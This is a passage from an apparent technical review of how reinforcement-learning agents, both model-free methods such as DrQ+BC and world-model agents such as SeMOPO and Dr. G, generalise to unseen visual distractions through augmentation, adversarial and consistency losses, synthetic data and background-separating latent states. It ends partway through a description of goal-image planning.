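Lu and colleagues' offline model-free agent, DrQ+BC, fell from 791 points to 11 under a new distraction, and they left open how such an agent could learn to cope with scenes missing from its training data. Some researchers have since kept the images and changed how the encoder learns from them. Others have altered the images, generated new data or recorded more scenes. More varied images seem to help most, though many of the tests of "unseen distractions" are easier than they sound.

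### Pretraining the encoder on recorded actions

DrQ+BC's encoder learns only from the critics, whose training targets are partly guesses. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces these with a more dependable target, the recorded action. Before any value learning starts, an encoder φ and a small network f learn to predict the action a from the image x. The method then discards f, freezes φ and trains DrQ+BC on the encoder's output. The loss compares only the directions of the two actions:

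‖ f(φ(x))/‖f(φ(x))‖ − a/‖a‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between the predicted and the recorded action. Take a body with two joints and recorded torques of 0.6 and 0.8. A prediction of 0.3 and 0.4 has a loss of zero because the ratio is right, while a prediction of 0.4 and −0.3 is at a right angle to the recorded action and has a loss of 2. The encoder therefore has to keep whatever determines which joints push which way, but not how hard the body pushes overall.

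This is close to behavioural cloning, which also trained encoders well in the experiments of Ortiz and colleagues. On 16 tasks with joint positions instead of images, agents with this kind of pretraining had a normalised score of 90, compared with 43 for one-step inverse models and 19 for forward models.

The paper also proves a guarantee for encoders that keep enough information to reproduce the recorded policy. The agent can still choose that policy, so an offline algorithm that is guaranteed to improve on the recordings keeps its guarantee, minus a term for the cloning error. This result does not extend to new backgrounds, because the cloning error covers only images like the recorded ones. Strictly, it also excludes agents that estimate values from the encoder's output, as DrQ+BC does. The paper gives a counterexample for that case but finds that estimating values this way works in practice.

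For the distraction test, the agents learned from a million steps of medium-expert cheetah data with distractions from V-D4RL. They then faced the clean scene, the distraction from their training data, and other distractions of the same severity that changed during the evaluation. Each cell gives the average return of plain DrQ+BC, then that of DrQ+BC with the pretrained encoder, over six training runs:

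| Severity | Clean scene | Training distraction | Changing distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46 → 114 | 425 → 710 | 45 → 113 |
| Medium | 37 → 104 | 586 → 702 | 15 → 28 |
| Hard | 13 → 65 | 497 → 609 | 19 → 17 |

At the easy level, pretraining more than doubled the agent's score under changing distractions. When the 7 points that random actions earn are subtracted from all scores, this score rose from 9 to 15 per cent of the score under the training distraction. At the medium level it rose from 1 to 3 per cent, and at the hard level there was no gain.

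The large gains under the training distraction are hard to interpret because the plain agent did unusually badly there. Lu and colleagues got more than 860 points from DrQ+BC under a familiar distraction without any pretraining. The improvement in the clean scene, which was also new to these agents, is more convincing because the pretrained agents scored higher there than the plain agents in both this experiment and that of Lu and colleagues. Still, 114 points is very low for a cheetah task in which agents can earn about 800.

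The loss helps explain why the gain is so small. If the same distraction is in every training image, it neither helps nor hinders predicting the action. The encoder can use it as a fixed reference for locating the legs, just as a critic-trained encoder can. According to the paper, the method still performs poorly when the test scene differs too much from the training scene, and it adds nothing when the recorded actions are uninformative.

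### Training against an adversary

If the recordings contain several scenes, the encoder can learn to remove whatever tells them apart. Domain adversarial training does this with an additional network, the discriminator, which receives the encoder's output and guesses which scene d the image came from. The discriminator learns to minimise its error

L_D = −ln D(d | φ(x))

while the encoder learns to minimise

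L_task − λ L_D

where L_task is the agent's usual loss and λ sets the strength of the adversary. The minus sign means that the encoder benefits when the discriminator guesses badly.

Suppose one of the encoder's output numbers is high in front of a brick wall and low in front of a blue sky. The discriminator soon learns to use this difference to identify the scene. An ordinary training step would widen the gap between the two values to make the scenes easier to tell apart, but the encoder takes the opposite step, which narrows it. The discriminator then learns to use another difference, and the process repeats. With four equally common scenes, the discriminator's loss rises to ln 4 (about 1.39), the level of random guessing, once the encoder's output no longer distinguishes them.

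*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied this idea to agents trained on only a few backgrounds, and reported a significant improvement on backgrounds they had not seen. Chang and colleagues applied adversarial training to offline data. Under random distractions, their agents outperformed the best earlier methods on both V-D4RL's distracted recordings and additional locomotion tasks that the team recorded. A randomly drawn distraction is almost certainly new in its details. But if the training scenes already vary in background, colour and camera position, the test is closer to showing the agent a new example of a familiar kind of distraction, such as a fifth background video after four others, than to showing it a new kind, such as a moved camera when the camera had always been fixed.

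Adversarial training can only teach the encoder to ignore differences that exist between the training scenes. If all recordings share one scene, the discriminator has nothing to distinguish, so this method could not have helped the DrQ+BC agent that trained on clean images alone. If the scenes are a brick wall and a sky, the encoder may still react to a passing shadow. The method also requires each recording to have a label identifying its scene. For a robot, this might be the time and place of the recording.

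A more serious problem arises when the scene is correlated with the agent's behaviour. Suppose a walker is running in half of the recordings and lying on the ground in the other half. If 90 per cent of the running was in front of the brick wall and 90 per cent of the lying in front of the sky, the background can be guessed from posture alone nine times out of ten. The encoder can then fool the discriminator completely only by hiding whether the walker is upright, which the policy needs to know. V-D4RL largely avoids this problem because the same kinds of controllers produced its clean and distracted recordings, but it would occur in a warehouse whose robots do one job by day and another at night.

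### Strong augmentation

With recordings from a single scene, an agent can still get variety from altered copies of the images. The random shift in DrQ+BC is a weak augmentation, as it moves the picture by a few pixels and leaves everything else alone. Strong augmentation changes how the scene looks. A random convolution replaces each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights across the whole image. This changes colours and textures but leaves most outlines where they were. An overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph y:

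x' = (1 − α)x + αy

With α = 0.5, a sky pixel of brightness 200 and a photograph pixel of brightness 60 blend to 130. The walker remains visible, with the photograph laid over it like a reflection in a window.

An agent trained on thousands of overlays has effectively seen thousands of backgrounds. If it then copes with a new video behind the walker, it has already had plenty of practice at ignoring unrelated pictures. Moving the camera makes the test harder, because neither a random convolution nor an overlay changes the viewpoint.

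Strong augmentation can also make value learning unstable, because the critic's training target depends on its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the true value is 100, but the critic estimates 70, 100 and 130 when three different photographs are overlaid on the image. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the same recorded step produces targets of 70.3, 100 and 129.7. The critic learns from one of these targets depending on which photograph is randomly drawn, and its errors then enter the targets for earlier steps. Shifting the image by a few pixels changes the estimates much less, so it adds little noise to the targets.

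Offline training adds a further difficulty because a policy that also selects its next action from a distorted image is more likely to select one that is absent from the recordings and whose value the critic cannot estimate reliably.

The main online methods keep the distorted images out of the targets. SODA, which Hansen and Wang introduced in 2021, separates the two tasks entirely. The policy and critics learn from ordinary images, while an additional loss trains the encoder to give a strongly altered image almost the same vector as the original. SVEA, another method from 2021, also shows altered images to the critic, but computes the target y from the original alone:

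½(Q(x, a) − y)² + ½(Q(x', a) − y)²

In the example above, the target is then the same whichever photograph the computer picks. The critic learns that a situation's value does not depend on the overlay, and errors the overlay causes in the critic's estimates do not affect the target.

In 2024, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen extended this approach to the policy. The policy receives altered images, but the value estimates for its actions come from the originals. *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce more realistic variations, and adjusts their strength to the agent's current return to keep training stable. An offline agent cannot use this adjustment directly because it plays no episodes during training and so has no current return to measure.

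*MaDi* (2023) trains a small network to darken the distracting parts of the image, using only the reward as a training signal. The network adds 0.2 per cent to the number of parameters. MaDi was competitive with the best methods of the time, and it did better than the methods it was compared with on a real robot arm with videos playing in the background. These experiments were online. Offline, the network would have to learn from value estimates that the agent cannot check by interacting with the environment.

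Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, object that the number of combinations augmentation has to cover grows exponentially with the number of factors that vary. Ten backgrounds, ten body colours and ten camera positions make 1,000 combinations, and adding ten kinds of lighting makes 10,000. They propose an agent that learns to represent each factor separately. However, augmentation need not cover every combination if the network learns to ignore each factor independently. Stone and colleagues found that combined distractions do more harm than their separate effects would predict, which suggests that networks often fail to learn this.

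### Consistency under offline training

Offline studies have mostly applied augmentation by adding altered copies of images to the dataset and training as usual. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the copies are better used in a consistency loss, which penalises any difference between the policy's outputs for an image and its altered copy.

Suppose the recorded torque is 0.8, and the policy outputs 0.6 for the original observation and 0.1 for the copy. Ordinary training on both pulls each output towards 0.8. A consistency loss pulls the two outputs towards each other, whether or not the recorded torque was good. The agent's usual loss, applied to the original, still determines which action the policy should take.

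Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target. The recordings came from a single shoulder position. The altered copies showed the same situation rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and the test included all other angles. The agent used implicit Q-learning, an offline method that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated value. The table gives average returns over 20 training runs, where a perfect score is about 1:

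| Recordings | No augmentation | Ordinary training on copies | Copies for the policy only | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In the "policy only" version, the value estimates come from the original observations, as in the 2024 online recipe. With expert recordings, this version works as well as the consistency loss, but with worse recordings it works less well. Applying the consistency loss to the network's last hidden layer instead of its output scored 0.95, 0.67 and 0.61. This approach never trains the final layer on the altered observations, so that layer can still respond to the rotation.

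Their explanation concerns the pessimism that offline methods use to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions. Suppose the recordings include a useful push of the leg in front of a blue sky but not in front of a brick wall. A pessimistic critic lowers its estimate for the push only in front of the wall. The policy then learns to depend on the background, even though the background has no effect on the physics. Pessimism can therefore make an agent react to a distraction if the recordings cover some scenes better than others.

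Weltevrede and colleagues prove that the amount of pessimism need not do harm if it is the same in all equivalent situations. Their theorem covers infinitely wide networks that learn from given value estimates, and requires the best action's value to stay sufficiently above the others. A second theorem shows that mild but uneven pessimism can generalise much worse than extreme but even pessimism. They checked this with the arm by lowering the values by up to 0.1, and then by up to 10. Between the two settings, the test score went from 0.92 to 0.99 with even pessimism and fell from 0.73 to 0.23 with uneven pessimism. Poor generalisation explains only part of that fall, because the score in the training situations also dropped, from 1.0 to 0.51.

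The experiment is a favourable case for the consistency loss, because rotating the arm and its surroundings leaves the task the same and the copies contain the same kind of change as the test. Weltevrede and colleagues did not test random convolutions, which, unlike rotations, can hide part of the body, for example by giving a leg the same colour as the sky. A consistency loss would then train the policy to give the same precise response even though the leg is no longer visible.

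### Generated data

In *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, Güzel, Bogunovic and Parker-Holder (2025) first augment the recorded images to make the data more diverse, then use a diffusion model to generate more data in latent space, as vectors instead of images. They train a model-free agent on the enlarged dataset without changing its algorithm.

A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise added to real examples. It generates a new example by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Synthetic Experience Replay*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023) had already used such a model to give agents more data than they had collected, including on V-D4RL. They wanted to make up for scarce data, since even small networks can overfit early in training. Güzel and colleagues wanted new scenes, so they apply augmentation first, because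 a diffusion model trained only on clean recordings would mostly generate more clean recordings.

They tested the method on V-D4RL and on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. On both, it significantly improved performance in unseen environments and narrowed the gap between training and test scores. New Procgen levels can differ in layout as well as appearance, so the Procgen results don't measure robustness to visual distractions alone.

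Image augmentation and synthetic data must help in different ways. The encoder learns from images, but the diffusion model generates vectors with no corresponding images, so its data can train the policy and the critics but not the encoder. Any reduction in the encoder's sensitivity to a new background must therefore come from the augmented images. The diffusion model may still help by filling in situations between the recorded ones, so that the policy chooses reasonable actions when the encoder's output is slightly off.

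The method also makes the distinction between model-free and model-based agents less clear. For value learning, each generated example needs a latent state, an action, a reward and the next latent state. A network that can generate such examples has learned which latent states tend to follow which actions, as a world model does. The agent learns from this predicted experience, although it doesn't plan with the network or train inside long imagined sequences.

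### More backgrounds or more recordings

Another option is to record the task in more places instead of altering the images. Stone and colleagues tested this in online reinforcement learning. They trained model-free agents with random crops on different numbers of background videos, up to 60, and tested them on 30 others. As the number of training videos grew, scores on the training videos fell, while scores on the unseen ones rose and then levelled off.

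They summarise the result more negatively, stating that generalisation to new backgrounds does not improve with additional scenes. Both statements can be true if the benefit comes from the first few videos. Further variety might still be useful despite the plateau. An agent can hardly do better on new videos than on familiar ones, and its scores on the familiar ones were falling. All agents trained for the same 500,000 simulator steps with the same small encoder, so they may have run out of training time or capacity.

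Moving backgrounds gave better results than still ones, perhaps because the agent sees a new picture at every frame instead of one per episode. Training with changing camera positions improved scores under camera changes, but training with random body colours made little difference. The agents were already fairly robust to new colours without it.

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of variety and quantity in offline data separately. They recorded expert play in all 16 Procgen games and kept each dataset at a million steps while raising the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, but scores on new levels rose substantially for all three methods they tested this way: behavioural cloning, an offline value-learning method and a Decision Transformer. When they kept 200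 levels and raised the number of steps from one million to ten million, scores rose only slightly and the gap between training and test levels stayed about the same.

A million steps provide an average of 5,000 steps per level with 200 levels, but only ten with 100,000, which is often less than one complete episode. Many of the 100,000 levels can therefore hardly appear in the data, which must be less varied than the full set of levels. Mediratta and colleagues also trained a new expert for each number of levels. An expert trained on 100,000 levels may play in a more general way that is easier to transfer, so some of the improvement could come from better demonstrations.

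Their comparison of methods gives reason not to expect value learning to solve the problem. With 200 training levels, behavioural cloning beat all the offline value-learning methods on both training and new levels, even when half the data came from a player half as good as the expert. On single levels with such mixed data, the value-learning methods matched or beat cloning in most games, so they seem to have trouble learning from many different levels at once. In the mixed-data experiment, the gap between training and new levels was similar for all methods, so cloning's lead came mostly from learning the training levels better. When the offline methods were trained on expert data, an online agent still did better than all of them on new levels.

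### The method or its images

More varied training images help model-free agents in Procgen, and the model-free walkers of Ortiz and colleagues, which had trained on many scenes, coped well with new ones. These results suggest that brittleness is not built into model-free agents. DrQ+BC probably collapsed in 2022 more because its training images showed at most two scenes than because it is model-free.

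The training method matters even when the images are the same. Without a world model, pretraining on actions improved results on the cheetah task, and a consistency loss improved them on the arm task. But the cheetah gain was small, which suggests that a better loss cannot make up for having seen only one scene. The arm gain was much larger, but in that experiment the altered copies supplied the missing variety.

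Varied images are not always enough either. In Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, cheetah agents trained by behavioral cloning on expert recordings still did badly under moving distractions, perhaps because the recordings showed so few postures.

None of these experiments rules out that a world-model agent needs fewer scenes than a model-free one. For someone with recordings from a single place, the more immediate limit is that overlays and colour changes can imitate new backgrounds and paint but cannot show a leg that was hidden behind the other during recording. Robustness to a moved camera is likely to require recordings from more than one position, or a simulator that can render those views.

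## World models designed to separate the agent from the background

Training on varied images made model-free agents more robust. Some world models instead change what the latent state has to contain. If the model stores the walker and the video behind it in separate vectors, or leaves the video out, the policy can act on the walker alone. Several such agents learn well with moving backgrounds, but few have been tested on scenes unlike those in their training data.

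### Why a moving background fills the latent state

When a video plays behind the walker, the decoder can't memorise the background, so the latent state has to describe it. Doing so can greatly reduce the reconstruction loss. Suppose the walker covers 5 per cent of a 64 by 64 image, so that about 11,670 of the 12,288 colour values belong to the background and 610 to the walker. If a short description of the video cuts the typical error of a background value from 0.2 to 0.1, DreamerV2's reconstruction loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors, falls by 175. The same improvement on the walker lowers it by 9. The extra information also raises the KL loss, which is in the same units, so describing the video reduces the total loss if the KL loss rises by less than 175.

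In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) use the term reconstruction bias for a training signal that grows with the area something covers rather than with its relevance. They demonstrate it with a geometric shape in front of random video frames. The agent's actions control the shape's form, size and colour, while its position jumps at random. DreamerV3's latent state recorded the position almost perfectly, although the position does not help predict what comes next. After 15 imagined steps, a classifier could no longer reliably identify the shape's form from the latent state.

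Dreamer's latent state must also keep anything from earlier frames that helps predict the next one, as Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. If a car drives past behind the walker, the latent state must keep the car's position and speed.

Storing the background takes up a world model's capacity, but it lowers performance only if capacity is short. Freed and colleagues trained a robot arm in front of photographs of 88 rooms, with one room per episode, and compared DreamerV3 with VIBES, their own world model, which does not reconstruct images. For individual latent states, they found the five most similar states from other episodes. In DreamerV3, about 41 per cent of these came from the same room, compared with 6 to 8 per cent in VIBES and about 1 per cent by chance. DreamerV3 still scored 607 at lifting a cube and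 851 at turning a tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, though these differences were not statistically significant. DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters as VIBES, and a much smaller version of DreamerV3 scored only 435 and 105.

### SeMOPO's two latent states

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SeMOPO*, addressed the offline case, with poor recordings and moving backgrounds. Their agent applies the division into a controlled and an exogenous part directly to the world model. It has two latent states, each with its own prediction network:

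agent part: s⁺_{t+1} ~ T⁺(s⁺_{t+1} | s⁺_t, a_t)

background part: s⁻_{t+1} ~ T⁻(s⁻_{t+1} | s⁻_t)

Only the agent part receives the action. A decoder reconstructs the whole image from both parts, and each part has its own KL loss. The model still has to encode the passing car, but it can do so in s⁻, which is not an input to the policy.

The loss does not guarantee this division. A network that receives the action can learn to ignore it, so T⁺ could model the car as well. Wan and colleagues argue that very random actions make this worse, because they obscure the effect of any one action. Their remedy, conservative sampling, trains the model on one recorded trajectory at a time. It draws from a pool that starts with a single trajectory and grows by one each epoch until it covers the whole dataset.

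The reasoning is that a single controller acts more consistently than a mixture. Suppose one controller always pushes the leg forwards in a given posture and another always pushes it backwards. The posture determines the action within either controller's recordings, but in an equal mixture each action has a probability of one half. Wan and colleagues prove that the average log-likelihood of the data is at least as high when each controller's recordings are taken separately, though they add that this doesn't guarantee a better model.

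The argument has a gap, because if the posture determines the action, it also determines what happens next, and T⁺ can predict the next posture without using the action. The model needs to see different actions in similar postures to learn an action's effect. The experimental evidence is more convincing. Across nine datasets, a run with conservative sampling had a more than 80 per cent chance of outscoring one with random sampling. When Wan and colleagues reconstructed images of the cheetah from s⁺ alone, the images preserved the body under conservative sampling but lost some of it under random sampling, especially with mixed data.

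SeMOPO also has a weakness when the task depends on something the agent can't move. The reward loss trains only the network that predicts rewards, so the reward does not shape either latent state. If the task were to reach a target that moves by itself, the target would belong in s⁻, which the policy does not receive as input. None of the four locomotion tasks in the study has such a target.

### A penalty for the agent part alone

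SeMOPO uses the same disagreement penalty as Offline DreamerV2, but applies it only to the networks' disagreement about the agent part, s⁺. The penalty weight λ is 10 and imagined rollouts are five steps long, as in most of the Offline DreamerV2 runs.

Wan and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that an unpredictable video inflates the penalty and makes the policy too cautious. They prove that the learned policy's return is at least any other policy's return minus 2λ times the other policy's average disagreement, so less disagreement gives a tighter guarantee. But a tighter guarantee need not mean a better policy. Suppose two torques lead to disagreements of 0.01 and 0.02 about the body, and the video adds 0.05 to both. The totals become 0.06 and 0.07, but the difference is still 0.01. Since the agent can't influence the video, a contribution that the video adds separately should not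 affect the choice between torques.

The harm more likely arises when a single latent state mixes the agent with the background. In frames from the cheetah task, Offline DreamerV2's disagreement was similar whenever the backgrounds were similar, even if the cheetah was moving very differently. A penalty based on that disagreement no longer steers the policy away from risky movements. SeMOPO's disagreement about the agent was 0.09 in three normal frames and 0.13 in three abnormal ones, while its disagreement about the background varied between 0.2 and 0.45. However, these are only a few chosen frames. The ablations vary the latent states and the sampling but not the penalty, so the penalty's own contribution remains unknown.

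### Results on LQV-D4RL

For the test, Wan and colleagues built LQV-D4RL, a collection of 15 datasets covering five tasks. Behind the bodies in the locomotion tasks, it shows grey videos of cars being driven. There are no expert data. The controllers that made the recordings had learned from the distracted images themselves, whereas those in V-D4RL read joint positions. Average returns over four training runs were:

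| Data | SeMOPO | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC | Cloning | InfoGating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 459 | 167 | 27 | 25 | 49 |
| Walker, mixed | 521 | 175 | 27 | 28 | 58 |
| Walker, medium | 273 | 68 | 390 | 413 | 98 |
| Cheetah, random | 254 | 40 | 94 | 22 | 58 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 258 | 66 | 166 | 20 | 267 |
| Cheetah, medium | 293 | 81 | 260 | 252 | 288 |
| Hopper, random | 58 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 67 |
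| Hopper, mixed | 77 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 45 |
| Hopper, medium | 105 | 2 | 68 | 35 | 49 |

SeMOPO beat Offline DreamerV2 on all nine datasets, usually scoring at least three times as high. Its advantage over model-free agents was largest where the recordings were poor. On medium walker data, cloning and DrQ+BC both beat SeMOPO. InfoGating, a model-free method that learns to remove image content the task does not need, matched SeMOPO on two of the cheetah datasets. In a car-racing game, SeMOPO scored 362 to 418, and Offline DreamerV2 scored 181 to 285. No agent learned to make the humanoid walk.

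World models that separate the agent from the background can perform worse than simpler ones when the data has no visual distractions. On V-D4RL's clean mixed data, SeMOPO scored 218 with the walker and 410 with the cheetah, while the simpler Offline DreamerV2 scored 565 and 616.

These scores mainly measure learning amid distractions, because the test backgrounds came from the same category of driving videos as the recordings. Wan and colleagues ran a smaller test with a new kind of background, replacing the grey ones with coloured ones. The next table gives each agent's score with both. On this scale, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns of any recorded episode of the task.

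| Data | SeMOPO | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Walker, mixed | 0.87 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cheetah, random | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.16 | 0.23 → 0.45 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.49 |

SeMOPO kept nearly all of its score on three datasets and lost two fifths of it on the fourth. Surprisingly, DrQ+BC scored at least as well on cheetah with coloured backgrounds as with grey ones, although its cheetah score had collapsed under a new distraction in 2022. This time, its training images had shown moving traffic instead of a single still scene. Changing only the colour is a mild test, and the walker scores are too low to be informative, but the cheetah results are further evidence that model-free agents are not inherently brittle.

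### Dr. G: clean training, unseen videos

*Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2023) uses a harder test. Its agent, Dr. G, trains with the Control Suite's plain background and is then tested with video backgrounds it has never seen. Dr. G keeps Dreamer's recurrent state-space model but does not reconstruct the image.

In place of reconstruction, Dr. G uses contrastive losses, which train a network to match two versions of the same thing and tell them apart from others. For every image in a batch, the agent makes a weakly altered copy, shifted by a few pixels, and a strongly altered one, blended with a photograph from a collection of 1.8 million. The encoder turns all copies into vectors. If m₊ is the similarity between the two copies of one image, and m_i its similarity to the strongly altered copy of another image i, the loss is

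−ln [exp(m₊) / (exp(m₊) + Σ_i exp(m_i))]

With four images in the batch, a similarity of 4 for the right match and 1 for each wrong one gives a loss of 0.14. If all four similarities are equal, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. The photograph can't help with the match because only one copy contains it, and the plain background can't help because it is the same in every image. The encoder therefore has to detect the walker's posture underneath the photograph.

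A similar loss trains the world model by matching the recurrent network's latent state with the encoding of the actual image. Without this loss, the scores were very poor, since nothing else replaced the reconstruction. The agent also has an inverse dynamics loss, which requires the action to be recoverable from two successive latent states of the world model. Removing it also lowered the scores considerably.

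Ha and colleagues trained all agents for 500,000 steps. In the easy test, a calm video replaces the sky. In the hard one, a busier video replaces the whole surroundings. Each cell gives the easy score and then the hard one:

| Agent | Walker, walking | Cheetah | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. G (world model, overlays) | 902 / 782 | 547 / 489 | 560 / 509 |
| Dreamer (world model, redraws images) | 1 / 1 | 48 / 28 | 60 / 52 |
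| DreamerPro (world model, no redrawing) | 24 / 3 | 41 / 32 | 68 / 63 |
| SODA (model-free, overlays) | 768 / 381 | 220 / 145 | 493 / 244 |
| CURL (model-free, contrastive loss) | 556 / 58 | 151 / 18 | 282 / 59 |
| SAC (model-free, no augmentation) | 104 / 49 | 80 / 81 | 116 / 77 |

SODA beat Dr. G on two tasks in the easy test (swinging up a pole and catching a ball in a cup), but Dr. G won all six tasks in the hard test.

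The baselines are directly relevant to the 2022 result. Dreamer, an unmodified world-model agent trained without distractions, did worse on average than SAC, which has neither a world model nor augmentation. DreamerPro, which leaves out reconstruction, also failed, so removing reconstruction is not enough to prepare an encoder for unseen scenes. By contrast, Offline DreamerV2 kept 37 to 70 per cent of its score after training without distractions, and DreamerV3 averaged 796 points with the walker in Park and colleagues' test.

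Several differences could explain the conflict. The hard videos replace the floor as well as the sky, while Park and colleagues included distractions as mild as a displaced lamp. The table has no clean scores, so it doesn't show how well Dreamer had learned to walk. Dreamer's score of 1 is also odd, because random actions earn about 42 and only a walker that lies almost still scores so low. Whatever the cause, a standard world model is not reliably robust to unseen backgrounds.

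It does not always fail, either. Ha and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms in surroundings altered at three levels of severity. When the task was to lift a pot with two arms, scores fell from 335 to 298 to 231 for DreamerPro, from 390 to 323 to 266 for SODA, and from 432 to 361 to 290 for Dr. G as severity increased. The three agents declined at similar rates, and Dr. G's lead was far smaller than with the walker.

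### What carries over to offline learning

Dr. G collects its own data, but its losses use only images and the actions between them, which a fixed dataset contains. Its encoder and world model could therefore train offline without changes. The policy would need a safeguard against the model's errors, such as Offline DreamerV2's disagreement penalty and shorter imagined sequences.

Narrow data may also weaken the contrastive loss. Expert recordings of a walker contain many nearly identical postures from successive strides. If two of them are in the same batch, the loss pushes their vectors apart even though the right action is the same, and the encoder may then encode irrelevant differences. Random or mixed data would cause less of a problem. Ha and colleagues did not test any of this, so we don't know how large Dr. G's advantage is offline.

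### Models that do not redraw the image

An encoder can also learn to ignore a video without overlays if the video is already in the training images. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, kept Dreamer's reward and KL losses and dropped the reconstruction loss. Their model maximises

Σ ln q(r_t | z_t)

while keeping the total KL divergence between posterior and prior below a limit ε. Suppose a television is on behind the robot. The prior can't predict the next picture on the screen, so recording it in the latent state would raise the KL divergence without improving the reward prediction. The cheapest solution is to leave it out.

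Zhu and colleagues tested this on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of training, the robot reached its goal in 62.5 per cent of attempts with their method and in none with Dreamer. However, the televisions were also on during training. The limit on information applies only to images the model trains on, and Zhu and colleagues state that their encoder is not invariant to new backgrounds.

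They therefore retrain the encoder in the new scene and freeze everything else. The retrained encoder must produce vectors within the range of those from the original scene, and must give matching vectors for ten pairs of recordings, each pair made with the same actions in the two scenes. When agents trained on still backgrounds were given moving ones, this retraining restored nearly all their performance within 50,000 steps. The method helps only after the scene has changed, and the paired recordings may be hard to obtain for a robot that has already left the laboratory.

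VIBES similarly learns to predict rewards and its own next latent state. Since an empty latent state is easy to predict, the encoder may discard too much. To counter this, a second network with access to all previous images also predicts the next latent state, and VIBES penalizes the encoder whenever this network does better. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that none of this forces the encoder to drop the background. A fixed amount of noise in the latent state encourages it to do so by limiting how much the state can hold.

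Other designs divide the image or the latent state by what the agent controls. *CF-JEPA* plans with the controllable part alone and needs no reward data. *StarWM* still reconstructs the image, but its latent state only has to encode the regions that an attention network selects. Actions are the main guide for this selection, but they can miss objects that matter to the task. With a continuous video in the background, adding reward prediction to the guidance raised the score from 391 to 789 when an arm had to reach a fixed target, and from 114 to 304 when the task was to catch a ball in a cup. The agent can't move the target and moves the ball only indirectly, so the actions alone did not mark either as important.

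*TaskSense* (2026) also keeps reconstruction but filters the image before encoding it, and it outperformed DreamerV3 on every task tested with distracting natural backgrounds. *ResWM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) encodes the difference between the features of successive frames, which should largely cancel out a still background but not a moving one. Its policy outputs a change to the previous action rather than a new action, which makes movements smoother. The paper announces experiments with moving backgrounds but reports results only for ordinary control tasks and Atari games, so its average of 925 on six control tasks is not evidence of robustness to distractions.

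### How much the world model contributes

Freed and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by keeping the VIBES network and changing only its loss. They trained on the Distracting Control Suite and tested with background videos held out from training. The agent averaged 417 points over six tasks with image reconstruction and 701 with the VIBES loss. DreamerV3 averaged 277. An earlier paper reported an average of 586 for CoRe, which trains a recurrent latent model with a contrastive loss instead of reconstructing images. It also reported 391 for CURL, a model-free agent, which places CURL between the two world models that reconstruct images. How the encoder was trained apparently mattered more than whether the agent had a world model.

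The benefit of dropping reconstruction varied greatly between tasks. It raised the score from 144 to 844 at catching the ball and from 360 to 930 at reaching the target. It made almost no difference with the cheetah (469 and 489), and with the walker the version with reconstruction scored slightly higher, at 639 to 574. A plausible reason is that a ball or a target covers far less of the image than a body does. The 2022 comparison used the walker and the cheetah, the two tasks on which reconstruction seems to do the least harm.

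When agents train on clean images and are tested with unseen videos, most of the gain must come from the overlays and the losses that use them. Dreamer and Dr. G share the same kind of world model, but Dreamer averaged 52 in the hard test and Dr. G averaged 509. SODA's score of 244, compared with 77 for SAC, suggests that overlays also help without a world model. The world model may amplify the benefit, because Dr. G scored about twice as high as SODA, but Dr. G's contrastive and inverse dynamics losses could also explain that lead. Training a model-free agent with the same losses would show whether the world model contributes.

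In offline RL, the clearest benefit of a world model is that it can learn from poor data. With driving videos in the background, SeMOPO scored 459 when trained on recordings of a walker acting randomly, while behavior cloning scored 25. When the recordings showed a half-competent walker, behavior cloning did better, scoring 413 to SeMOPO's 273 with the same videos.

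## Planning with world models when colours and backgrounds change

Dreamer-type agents train a policy inside their world model and then act using that policy. Some newer agents have no policy. They learn a predictor from recordings without rewards, then use it to search for actions that should produce the outcome shown in a goal picture. The same model can be used for many goals, since a new goal needs only a new picture. But every plan depends on the encoder and predictor, and in tests from 2026 these agents' success rates dropped sharply when colours changed.

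### From a goal image to a plan

The encoder turns the current image into a latent state z₁ and the goal image into z_g. Given a sequence of actions, the predictor f works out the later states one at a time, and the planner compares the last one with the goal:

ẑ_{t+1} = f(ẑ_t, a_t), starting from ẑ₁ = z₁

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

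1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, at first with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every action.
2. Run each sequence through the predictor and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Set the mean and standard deviation of the distribution to those of the 30.
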